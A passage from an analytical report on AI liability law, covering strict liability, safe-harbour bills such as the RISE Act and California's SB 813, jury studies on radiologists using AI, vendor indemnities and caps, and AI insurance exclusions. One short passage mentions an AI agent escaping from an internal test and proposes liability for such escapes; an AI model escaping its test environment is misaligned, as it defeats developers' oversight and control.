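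A second remedy is to protect some investigations from use in court. American judges already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when it is offered to prove negligence, and federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. Victims would lose some of their best evidence under such a rule, but this would matter less under strict liability because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

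### Bankruptcy, open models and lost innovation

The 10²⁶ threshold is supposed to confine strict liability to the richest developers, but a developer could reach it for about $93 million. At realistic speeds, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and the lower estimate in Forlini's article implies the hourly price used here. That is less than a tenth of the $1 billion in damage that triggers the bill, so a developer that had spent most of its money on training could be unable to pay such a judgment from the start. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear law does for power plants, whose strict liability is usually capped. The punitive damages he proposes would also help, because developers would pay them after small accidents, while they are still solvent.

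Open models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder case. The developer cannot monitor or correct a copy on somebody else's computer. The bill on catastrophic harm would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model. This is defensible because deciding whether to release the model is the developer's last precaution, and the developer can first test how easily people can remove the safeguards. But open models also have benefits that their developers are not paid for. Hugging Face relied on one to contain the attack when commercial tools refused. If developers had to pay for disasters but earned nothing when their models helped stop attacks, some would stop releasing useful models.

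Many of the best open models come from China, where an American judgment may be impossible to enforce. Under the product liability bill, victims could instead seek compensation from other companies in the chain that helped cause the harm, including distributors, such as Hugging Face, that host a defective model. Supporters justify the bill by the developer's superior knowledge, but it could make a hosting company pay for harm from a model that it did not train and could hardly test. The bill on catastrophic harm avoids this by exempting distributors and deployers, but victims may then receive nothing.

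Several Republican senators at the September hearing opposed anything that might slow American companies down in their competition with China. Supporters of strict liability reply that it creates no new losses, because strangers already bear them. That is true, but developers also create benefits that they cannot charge for. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million, benefits other people by $100 million, and causes strangers an expected $60 million of harm despite reasonable care. Society gains $90 million from the model, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million and cancel it. If the expected harm were $200 million, cancelling it would be the right outcome. Nobody has reliable figures for these benefits or harms, which is a good reason to limit strict liability to activities whose benefits don't depend on the danger.

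Internal tests are one such activity. OpenAI could have learned what its models could do just as well with the monitors running, so making developers strictly liable whenever an agent escapes from a test would prevent little useful research. Such a rule would cover break-ins far below the $1 billion threshold, but it would help companies like Hugging Face only if it also covered financial losses.

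## Safe-harbour bills: immunity in return for disclosure or certification

Some legislators want to move the law away from strict liability and protect developers that meet certain conditions, such as publishing information about their AI systems or having a private body certify them. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour. It fixes in advance how much care is enough, whereas in a negligence case a court decides this after the accident.

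### The RISE Act

Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. This means a licensed person, such as a doctor or lawyer, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the bill in June 2025. To qualify, a developer must provide:

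- a public "model card" that covers the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses and limitations
- a public "model specification", which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any that users cannot normally see
- clear documentation for professionals on the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits

The developer may remove trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing. It has 30 days to update the documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new type of failure. A developer that misses this deadline loses its immunity only if the lack of an update causes harm after the 30 days. An injured patient might therefore have to prove that the doctor would have read the update and acted differently.

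The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It also does not cover products that people use without a professional, so families like the Raines could still sue. The immunity overrides state law where it applies.

The professional and, in many cases, the employer remain liable under ordinary malpractice law, but they usually pay only if somebody was careless. If a careful doctor relies on a wrong result from an AI tool, neither the doctor nor the developer pays, and the patient bears the loss. The immunity also covers claims by people who are not clients. If an architect uses AI to design a balcony and the balcony falls on a passer-by, the passer-by cannot sue the AI developer.

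According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability slows the adoption of useful tools, and professionals cannot judge tools they know little about. De Chiara and colleagues' model supports the second point, because in it, operator liability works well when buyers can observe a system's accuracy. Model cards could help buyers do that. The bill requires the cards to be at least as rigorous as competitors' cards, but developers would write their own and nobody would have to check them.

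According to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), the bill has no co-sponsors and has not advanced since its introduction. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### A flaw that the developer knows about

Suppose a developer sells hospitals a tool for detecting bleeding in brain scans, then discovers that it often misses bleeds in images from one type of scanner. Repairing the tool would cost $100,000, and leaving it unrepaired would cause an expected $500,000 of harm to patients. Under negligence law, if victims can prove their claims, the developer will repair the tool because doing so saves it $400,000.

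Under the RISE Act, the developer can instead add a paragraph about the flaw to its documents within 30 days and keep its immunity. The repair would then save it nothing in damages unless a patient could persuade a court that leaving a known flaw in place was reckless. The developer would answer that it had warned the hospitals. It has a financial reason to make the repair only if it sees more than a 20% chance of losing this argument, since the repair costs $100,000 and the damages would be $500,000.

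The warning is still useful. Suppose 200 hospitals each spend $1,000 on rechecking the affected scans, and this prevents 80% of the harm. The total cost falls from $500,000 to $300,000, with $200,000 for rechecking and $100,000 in remaining harm, but this is still three times the $100,000 cost of the repair. The hospitals would gain by paying for the repair together, at $500 each, but each has a reason to wait for the others. Competition may do more to get the tool repaired. If the developer earns $15,000 from each hospital and seven of them threaten to switch to a rival, it will lose $105,000 unless it repairs the tool.

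The bill also gives developers little reason to look for flaws, because the 30 days start only when they discover one. Ramakrishnan's objection to liability based on what a developer knows therefore applies to this immunity too.

Fixing the standard in advance can also prevent waste. Suppose a different test would cost $200,000 and prevent only $50,000 of harm. A court should not hold a developer liable for skipping it, but juries are unpredictable, and the developer expects to lose $300,000 in lawsuits if it skips the test. It therefore buys the test or keeps a useful product off the market. A safe harbour that did not require the test would save society $150,000.

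Congress could keep this benefit and deal with the brain-scan flaw by ending immunity for any known flaw that costs less to repair than the harm it is likely to cause. Courts would again have to estimate costs and harms, so developers would lose some certainty, but only about flaws they had already found.

### When a radiologist disagrees with the AI

If the developer is immune, a patient's compensation depends largely on how jurors judge the doctor. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher, and colleagues studied such judgments with more than 1,300 mock jurors in a study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), each participant read about two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest,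 which delayed treatment and led to that patient's death.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI tool had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the tool's error rates. The results for four versions of the brain case were:

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
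|---|---|
| No AI tool | Just over 56% |
| The tool also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The tool also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The tool found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The RISE Act makes little difference when the tool finds the bleed and the radiologist overrules it, because the tool was right and the patient will probably win against the radiologist. It matters much more when both miss the bleed. The tool's error then contributed to the harm, but under the Act the patient can sue only the radiologist or the hospital. If verdicts followed individual jurors' opinions, a patient with a $1,000,000 loss would recover $500,000 on average.

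Disclosure could reduce the patient's average recovery further. The RISE Act requires developers to publish performance figures, which radiologists' lawyers could show to juries. In the study, learning the error rate reduced jurors' support for the patient from a half to a third, which would cut the average recovery to about $333,000. The disclosure that gives the developer immunity might therefore also help the doctor avoid liability. However, the study used mock jurors, who could not choose to blame a developer.

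Liability can also make doctors too deferential to AI. A radiologist who overrules an AI's alarm faces a hostile jury if the alarm was correct, but is never sued if it was false. Study co-author Grayson Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests, which raise healthcare costs for everyone.

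Hospitals can reduce the problem by having radiologists read each scan once before seeing the AI's result and once after. In the team's follow-up with 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026, the AI again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% found the radiologist careless after a single reading, compared with 53% after two. Reading twice takes more time, but the first reading gives the hospital an opinion that the AI has not influenced.

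The effect also appears outside radiology. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave 1,202 American adults a case about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose, and participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

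| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points, a modest difference that still gives doctors a legal reason to agree with the AI. Among 248 German doctors, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, the AI's support clearly improved the rating only for the non-standard dose.

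### California's SB 813 and private certifiers

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in March 2025, would have had the Attorney General choose private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each organization would have submitted its own plan for auditing developers, dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, and withdrawing certificates from systems that no longer met its standards.

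If a certified system injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that the defence would have protected deployers and users as well as developers. In its example, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer.

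The bill's supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators, and that independent experts could update standards more quickly. Certification would have been voluntary, so the legal protection was the incentive for developers to seek it.

The committee worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. If one certifier requires $1,000,000 of testing and another requires $200,000, a developer saves $800,000 by choosing the second and gets the same protection. The Attorney General could have removed a certifier if a system it approved caused significant harm, but could not have changed the certifier's plan. Each certifier would also have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, considered itself one of the few bodies qualified to become a certifier.

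Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary if the standards were good and unfair if they were bad. A developer that meets a good standard can already cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The argument is persuasive as far as victims are concerned, but the group underestimates the value of certainty to a small developer that cannot afford a trial. Business groups also opposed the bill, partly because they thought it gave industry too little say in the standards.

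In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which claimants could overcome with evidence. This protected developers much less, because claimants in negligence cases must prove carelessness anyway. A later version, which the state Senate passed in January 2026, would have created a state commission to oversee the certifiers.

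Governor Gavin Newsom signed a still weaker version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which grants no immunity and requires no audits. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These verifiers can charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

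The table shows how the versions would differ in their effects on the brain-scan flaw, assuming that hospitals ignore any warning and that victims can prove everything else.

| Rule | Developer's expected damages if it leaves the flaw | Does it repair the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $500,000 | Yes |
| RISE Act, with no chance of a finding of recklessness | $0 | No |
| RISE Act, with a 30% chance of such a finding | $150,000 | Yes |
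| SB 813 as introduced, for a certified tool | $0 | No |
| SB 813 as enacted, if an audit persuades half of all juries | $250,000 | Yes |

The fourth row applies if knowingly leaving the flaw unfixed does not count as intentional misconduct. The last row probably overstates the value of an audit, because few juries would excuse a developer that found a dangerous flaw and did nothing.

### Texas and Illinois

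Texas has enacted a safe harbour that protects companies against state enforcement but not against victims' claims. Since January 2026, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has let the attorney general seek penalties for prohibited uses of AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the Act does not let private individuals sue, and that a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot correct.

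Under the Texas Act, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through its own testing. DLA Piper (2025) lists a separate defence for companies that substantially comply with a recognised framework, such as the AI risk guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* gives a narrower reading, in which following a framework protects a company only for violations it discovers itself. This reading fits the wording better because the sentence about frameworks ends with "an internal review process".

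The testing defence avoids the main weakness of the RISE Act, because a company has to look for problems to use the defence. It also takes little away from victims, since the Act never gave them a claim.

Illinois considered a much broader protection in SB 3444, a bill OpenAI initiated, which would have covered "critical harms" from the most advanced models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that acts without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If an AI agent broke into hospital computers and caused 100 deaths, those deaths would probably qualify.

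Under the bill, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. It would not have to follow the protocol after release to keep this protection. A developer could also qualify by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency or accepting the EU's safety requirements for advanced models.

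The threshold has the strange result that a developer can owe less for causing more harm. If a court values each death at $10 million, a careless developer whose agent kills 99 people owes $990 million, but one whose agent kills 100 owes nothing. A statutory cap on damages would at least let victims recover up to the cap. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same threshold to make liability stricter.

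OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove, and that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it does something highly dangerous. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the poll question, as Wisor describes it, did not mention the conditions companies would have to meet to be exempt.

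The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee in May 2026 without voting on it. Illinois then enacted a different law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's core requirements as substantially the same as those in California and New York. These laws weaken the case for trading immunity for disclosure, because a state can require disclosure without granting immunity.

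### Evidence from medical malpractice

The American states of Maine, Florida, Minnesota and Vermont briefly experimented in the 1990s with safe harbours for doctors who followed clinical guidelines (Mello and Kachalia, 2016, *Medical Malpractice*). In Maine, doctors in four specialties could join a five-year scheme and use compliance with selected guidelines as a defence. Most members of the committee that chose the guidelines were doctors, so the choice risked looking biased. Some of the guidelines also went out of date. Standards for AI would probably become outdated sooner, because companies replace AI models far more often than doctors replace guidelines.

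The best evidence on who would win or lose comes from Oregon. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and estimated how a safe harbour would have changed them. Only 1%, or about three claims, would have switched in the doctor's favour, presumably because doctors who follow recognised guidelines win most cases anyway. Ubel (2014) reports that another 14 claims would probably have gone against the doctor, because the harm came from not following a guideline. In 41 cases, or 15%, following the guidelines would have prevented the harm.

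These results suggest that a safe harbour need not leave many victims uncompensated if it rewards conduct that protects them, and if victims can use a breach of the standard as evidence. But the study applied a hypothetical rule to old claims, so it cannot show whether the rule would have led doctors to follow the guidelines more often.

Courts can also give guidelines weight without making them conclusive. Under the American Law Institute's new malpractice rules, compliance with an authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that a doctor took proper care, as Hall (2025) explains in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*. The patient can still present evidence that the doctor was negligent, much as a claimant can under the final version of SB 813. Hall argues that guidelines deserve special weight because medicine sets its own standard of care, unlike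 the tugboat industry in Learned Hand's case. AI developers are closer to the tugboat owners, because they have no licensed profession with settled standards.

The Oregon evidence supports the RISE Act much less than it supports a demanding certification scheme. A guideline that requires a doctor to check a patient's allergies prevents harm when the doctor follows it, but a developer can meet every condition of the RISE Act by describing a flaw accurately, without fixing it.

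## Contracts between AI vendors and business customers: indemnities and liability caps

A developer can limit what it owes its business customers by contract, without a safe-harbour law. Most businesses that deploy AI buy it on standard terms from a vendor such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those terms usually contain indemnities, in which each side promises to cover certain legal claims against the other, and a cap on most other liability between them.

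### What the vendors promise

Vendors mainly promise to protect customers against copyright claims. Suppose a hotel chain uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a brochure, and the text repeats several paragraphs of a travel guide. If the guide's publisher sues the hotel chain, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require Anthropic to defend the case and pay any damages. Anthropic makes no such promise if the brochure instead gives the wrong opening date for a ski lift and a tour operator loses money.

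By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic all offered some protection against copyright claims, generally only to paying customers, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Microsoft protects customers who use its Copilot products. It also protects those who build on OpenAI's models through its cloud, if they use the safety filters it requires.

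The table compares the business terms of three vendors. OpenAI's column combines its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, with its May 2025 services agreement. The January 2026 version of that agreement keeps the same cap and copyright indemnity, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to online terms. Google's column draws on Google Cloud's general terms and on a clause about AI output in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

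| | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor covers | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | The same, for listed AI services that the customer pays for | The same, for paid use |
| Customer can lose this cover if | It ignored safety or citation features, changed the output, or should have known that it infringed | It ignored tools for responsible use, or kept using the output after a complaint | It changed the output, or should have known that it infringed |
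| Customer covers | Claims related to its applications, inputs and outputs, or to breaches of the agreement | Claims arising from its applications and data, or from banned uses | Claims related to its inputs, or to breaches of the usage rules |
| Cap on most other liability | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services | 12 months' fees |
| Does the cap limit the indemnities? | No | No | No |
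| Do consumers also indemnify the vendor? | No, only businesses | No, only businesses | Yes, if they breach the terms |

Most of the exceptions concern things the customer controls. All three vendors refuse to cover trademark claims over output that a customer uses in trade, since a vendor cannot know what name the customer will print on its products. OpenAI's condition about safety features is sensible, because using a filter is a small burden for the customer.

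The exceptions for altered output are less reasonable. OpenAI withdraws its cover if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products, which is common in commercial use. Anthropic's similar exception applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change or combination. A hotel chain that adds its own photographs should therefore keep Anthropic's cover for the copied paragraphs, but might lose OpenAI's if it edits the text.

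The contracts make the customer responsible for wrong answers. Anthropic requires customers to decide whether a person should review the output and to warn their own users to check factual statements. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. Google Cloud forbids uses in which a failure would reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or property damage, and a customer that breaks this rule must cover the resulting claims against Google. ConductAtlas reports that Google extended these restrictions and the customer's indemnity to AI agents in October 2026.

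Consumers can recover very little under the standard terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap its liability at the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the last 12 months, while Google's cap is at least $200. Google also dropped its promise to provide services with "reasonable skill and care" in 2026, according to ConductAtlas. A free ChatGPT user who lost $650 because of a wrong answer about air fares could claim at most $100 under OpenAI's terms. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, so they are a much weaker defence in cases like *Raine*.

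Other vendors often offer businesses less than these three do. The contract-analysis company TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability but only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, according to figures that Stanford University's CodeX centre published in March 2025. Only 17% of AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation. OpenAI makes this promise, but Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that the output is accurate.

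### A $5 million loss and a $200,000 cap

Suppose the garden centre from the first example belongs to a chain that pays a vendor $200,000 a year for the model behind its chatbot. Customers follow the chatbot's advice to use ten times the right amount of weedkiller, and the runoff kills $5 million worth of fish at several farms. To keep the example simple, the customers are not at fault.

The fish farms sue the chain and win the full $5 million. The vendor's indemnity does not cover the loss, because this is not a copyright claim. To recover up to $200,000 from the vendor, the chain must show that the vendor broke the contract or was negligent, although the vendor never promised accurate answers. The vendor can also argue that the chain's debt to the farms is an indirect loss, which the standard terms exclude altogether. The chain therefore bears at least $4.8 million, or 96% of the loss,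 before any payment from its own insurer.

The farms never agreed to the cap, so it does not limit what they can claim from the vendor. Suppose they sue both companies, and a court applying proportionate liability puts 60% of the fault on the chain and 40% on the vendor. The vendor then owes the farms $2 million. But if the chain has promised to cover claims arising from its application, as OpenAI and Google Cloud require, the vendor can try to recover that $2 million from the chain, and no cap applies to the chain's promise.

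| Situation | Chain bears | Vendor bears | Fish farms bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms sue only the chain, which recovers the capped amount | $4.8m | $0.2m | $0 |
| The same, but the chain has only $1m | $1m | $0.2m | $3.8m |
| Farms sue both, and the chain has not indemnified the vendor | $3m | $2m | $0 |
| Farms sue both, and the chain has indemnified the vendor | $5m | $0 | $0 |
| Farms sue both, there is no indemnity, and the chain has only $1m | $1m | $2m | $2m |
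| Farms sue both, there is an indemnity, and the chain has only $1m | $1m | $1.6m | $2.4m |

In the last row, the chain owes $3 million to the farms and $2 million to the vendor, but has only $1 million. If its creditors share that money in proportion to their claims, the farms receive $600,000 and the vendor $400,000. The indemnity therefore costs the farms $400,000, even though they were not parties to the contract.

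Courts may not enforce the indemnity this far. Under California law, which governs Google Cloud's contracts with most American businesses, a general indemnity usually does not cover the other side's active negligence unless the wording is explicit.

The cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose 100 customers face the same risk as the chain, and the vendor could reduce each one's yearly chance of a $5 million loss by one percentage point by spending $1 million on testing. The tests would prevent $5 million of expected losses but save the vendor at most $200,000 in capped damages. The customers would gain by splitting the cost at $10,000 each. But each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, like the hospitals with the faulty brain-scan tool.

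The vendor may still run the tests if customers can see the improvement and will pay more for it, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model. The cap therefore probably does less harm when the customer is a large chain that can compare AI models than when the customer is a single garden centre.

### Why vendors cover copyright but not wrong answers

The vendor can usually prevent copyright claims at the lowest cost, because it chose the training data and can license works, remove them or stop the model from reproducing them. A customer such as a hotel chain that uses the model to write a brochure cannot compare the text with every travel guide ever published.

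The harm from a wrong answer depends much more on the customer than on the vendor. If a model overstates a dose of weedkiller tenfold, the error is harmless in a novel but can cost millions when a shop's chatbot gives it to shoppers, and the vendor may not know how the customer will use the model. The customer can also add checks that suit its business, such as a list of maximum doses.

Vendors generally charge customers by how much they use a model, not by how much damage a mistake could do. Suppose 99 customers use a model for harmless drafts and one uses it for work where wrong answers cause an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If the vendor covered these losses and spread the cost equally, each customer would pay an extra $500. The 99 would have a reason to switch to a vendor without such cover, while the risky customer would stay and have less reason to check the output.

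Copyright losses are easier to predict than losses from wrong answers, which have no comparable scale of damages. American courts can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, though a customer that knew about the infringement has already lost its indemnity. Rights holders can claim their actual losses instead. They also sue developers directly, so an AI company faces much of the copyright risk whether or not it indemnifies its customers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

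Bargaining power probably matters too. Google Cloud presented its indemnity as a way to help businesses get the best out of generative AI. Customers can easily compare copyright promises, so once some vendors offered one, others had a commercial reason to follow. Promising accurate answers would cost vendors much more, and customers have little leverage to demand it when the leading vendors all refuse.

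However, lack of control is a poor excuse when the vendor's own update causes the problem. If the garden chain tested the chatbot thoroughly in March and the vendor changed the model in April, the vendor had the better chance of noticing that the new version recommended dangerous doses. A contract could require the vendor to cover losses, up to five times the annual fee, from updates that make a model fail tests it previously passed. In the example, the vendor would pay up to $1 million, and the chain would still bear $4 million and have a strong reason to check doses itself.

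### Job applicants and hiring software

Job applicants are not parties to the contract between an employer and its software vendor, so the cap in that contract does not limit what the vendor owes them. But American discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, so it was unclear whether the vendor owed applicants anything. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, concerns this question.

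Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its hiring software. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software, because the employers had allegedly let the software reject candidates or move them forward. She distinguished this from a simple tool such as a spreadsheet, which only carries out the employer's instructions. She dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.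 Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

The agency ruling puts potential liability on the vendor, which is well placed to detect bias. Suppose a tool recommends 12% of younger applicants and 10% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 50 applicants in each group would expect six recommendations in one and five in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A vendor with 500,000 applicants in each group would see 60,000 and 50,000, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The employer is still better placed to decide whether the qualities it asks the tool to look for are relevant to the job.

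Direct liability would achieve much less if the vendor could pass the cost back to employers through an indemnity. Courts have sometimes refused to allow this in discrimination cases. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court stopped an apartment developer from making its architect pay for homes that did not meet accessibility rules. The court reasoned that the developer would have less incentive to obey the law if it could shift the whole cost. Workday's customers could use the same reasoning against an indemnity that made them pay for Workday's discrimination.

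Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect in January 2027, divides fault between developers and deployers in section 6-1-1707 of the state's code. If a rejected job applicant loses $100,000 and the court puts 30% of the fault on the vendor, the vendor owes $30,000, even if its contract with the employer caps its liability at $10,000. This liability gives the vendor a reason to test for bias only if an indemnity cannot require the employer to reimburse the $30,000.

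Contracts may still influence how Colorado courts divide the loss. A developer owes nothing when a deployer uses a system for something other than its intended purpose, so the developer has a reason to define that purpose narrowly. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, prohibit using output about a person to make employment decisions. If a manager ranked applicants with a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI could argue that the employer should bear the whole loss. As with ChatGPT's age limit, the argument is weaker if OpenAI knows that many people ignore the rule.

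### English law and small deployers

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, concluded in July 2026 that England does not need a special liability law for AI. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the group expects contracts to remain the main way for companies to divide AI losses. Negligence law would cover most people outside those contracts, such as a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's wrong diagnosis. Strict product liability would seldom help, because English law probably treats a smart fridge, but not a standalone AI system, as a product.

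Clyde & Co give the example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a popular product, costing it millions in sales. The retailer would probably recover nothing under terms like those in the table, which exclude lost profits. Suing the model's developer for negligence would rarely help either, since English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss to somebody who has no contract or close relationship with the defendant. This result is defensible if the retailer could have checked the forecast against the previous year's sales.

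Letting contracts decide who bears the losses is harder to defend when the customer cannot negotiate. If a dental practice pays $2,400 a year for a chatbot, the vendor's liability is capped at $2,400, although a wrong answer about medication could cause a loss of millions. The practice accepts the terms when it opens an account, and Anthropic can change them with 30 days' notice. Under Anthropic's terms, neither side counts as the drafter. This clause is meant to remove a traditional protection for customers, that courts interpret unclear clauses against the company that wrote them.

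English law gives small businesses some help. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a liability cap in its standard terms must be reasonable. Courts can consider each side's bargaining strength and whether the company could have bought insurance. But the Act generally does not apply if the contract chooses foreign law, unless that choice was made mainly to avoid the Act. Anthropic's terms put British customers under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would restrict liability limits in contracts between developers and deployers.

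Removing the cap could also hurt small deployers. If the dental practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, covering that risk would cost the vendor an average of $5,000 a year, more than twice what the practice pays. The vendor would have to triple its price or turn the practice away. Legislators could more easily justify a ban on indemnities that make a small customer pay for the vendor's own fault. Such a ban would leave the cap in place between the two companies, and the vendor would bear only the share of an outsider's loss that a court assigned to it.

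## The insurance market: exclusions and new AI policies

A garden centre that cannot recover a loss from its AI vendor may still have insurance. Most American businesses buy commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which covers them when they injure somebody, damage property or face claims such as defamation. Suppose the garden centre's chatbot tells a customer that a patio heater is safe to use in a closed shed, and the resulting fire spreads to a neighbour's workshop. An older CGL policy does not mention AI, so the insurer would probably have to pay for the workshop, just as if a shop assistant had given the advice.

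Some policies provide what insurers call "silent" cover for AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) defines silent AI exposure as AI-related risks that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes. Several kinds of insurance contain it. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), directors' and officers' insurance may pay when investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, and cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

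Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026, and that insurers had not priced it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. But Gregory Allen's September 2026 study for the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that the broker Lockton Re also thinks CGL insurers do not price AI risks.

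Silent cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, does little for safety because the insurer never asks whether the policyholder tests its chatbot. Customers may also find that they are not covered when they expected to be. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

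### The exclusions of January 2026

Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it made available three optional amendments that exclude generative AI from coverage.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes | A business it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop whose chatbot gives dangerous advice |
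| CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation | A company that publishes AI-written advertisements |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | A manufacturer or builder that uses AI in its designs |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents. A chatbot clearly fits this definition. An insurer might also argue that the AI component in the insulin pump creates a "response" whenever it predicts a patient's blood sugar, though few engineers would call that component generative.

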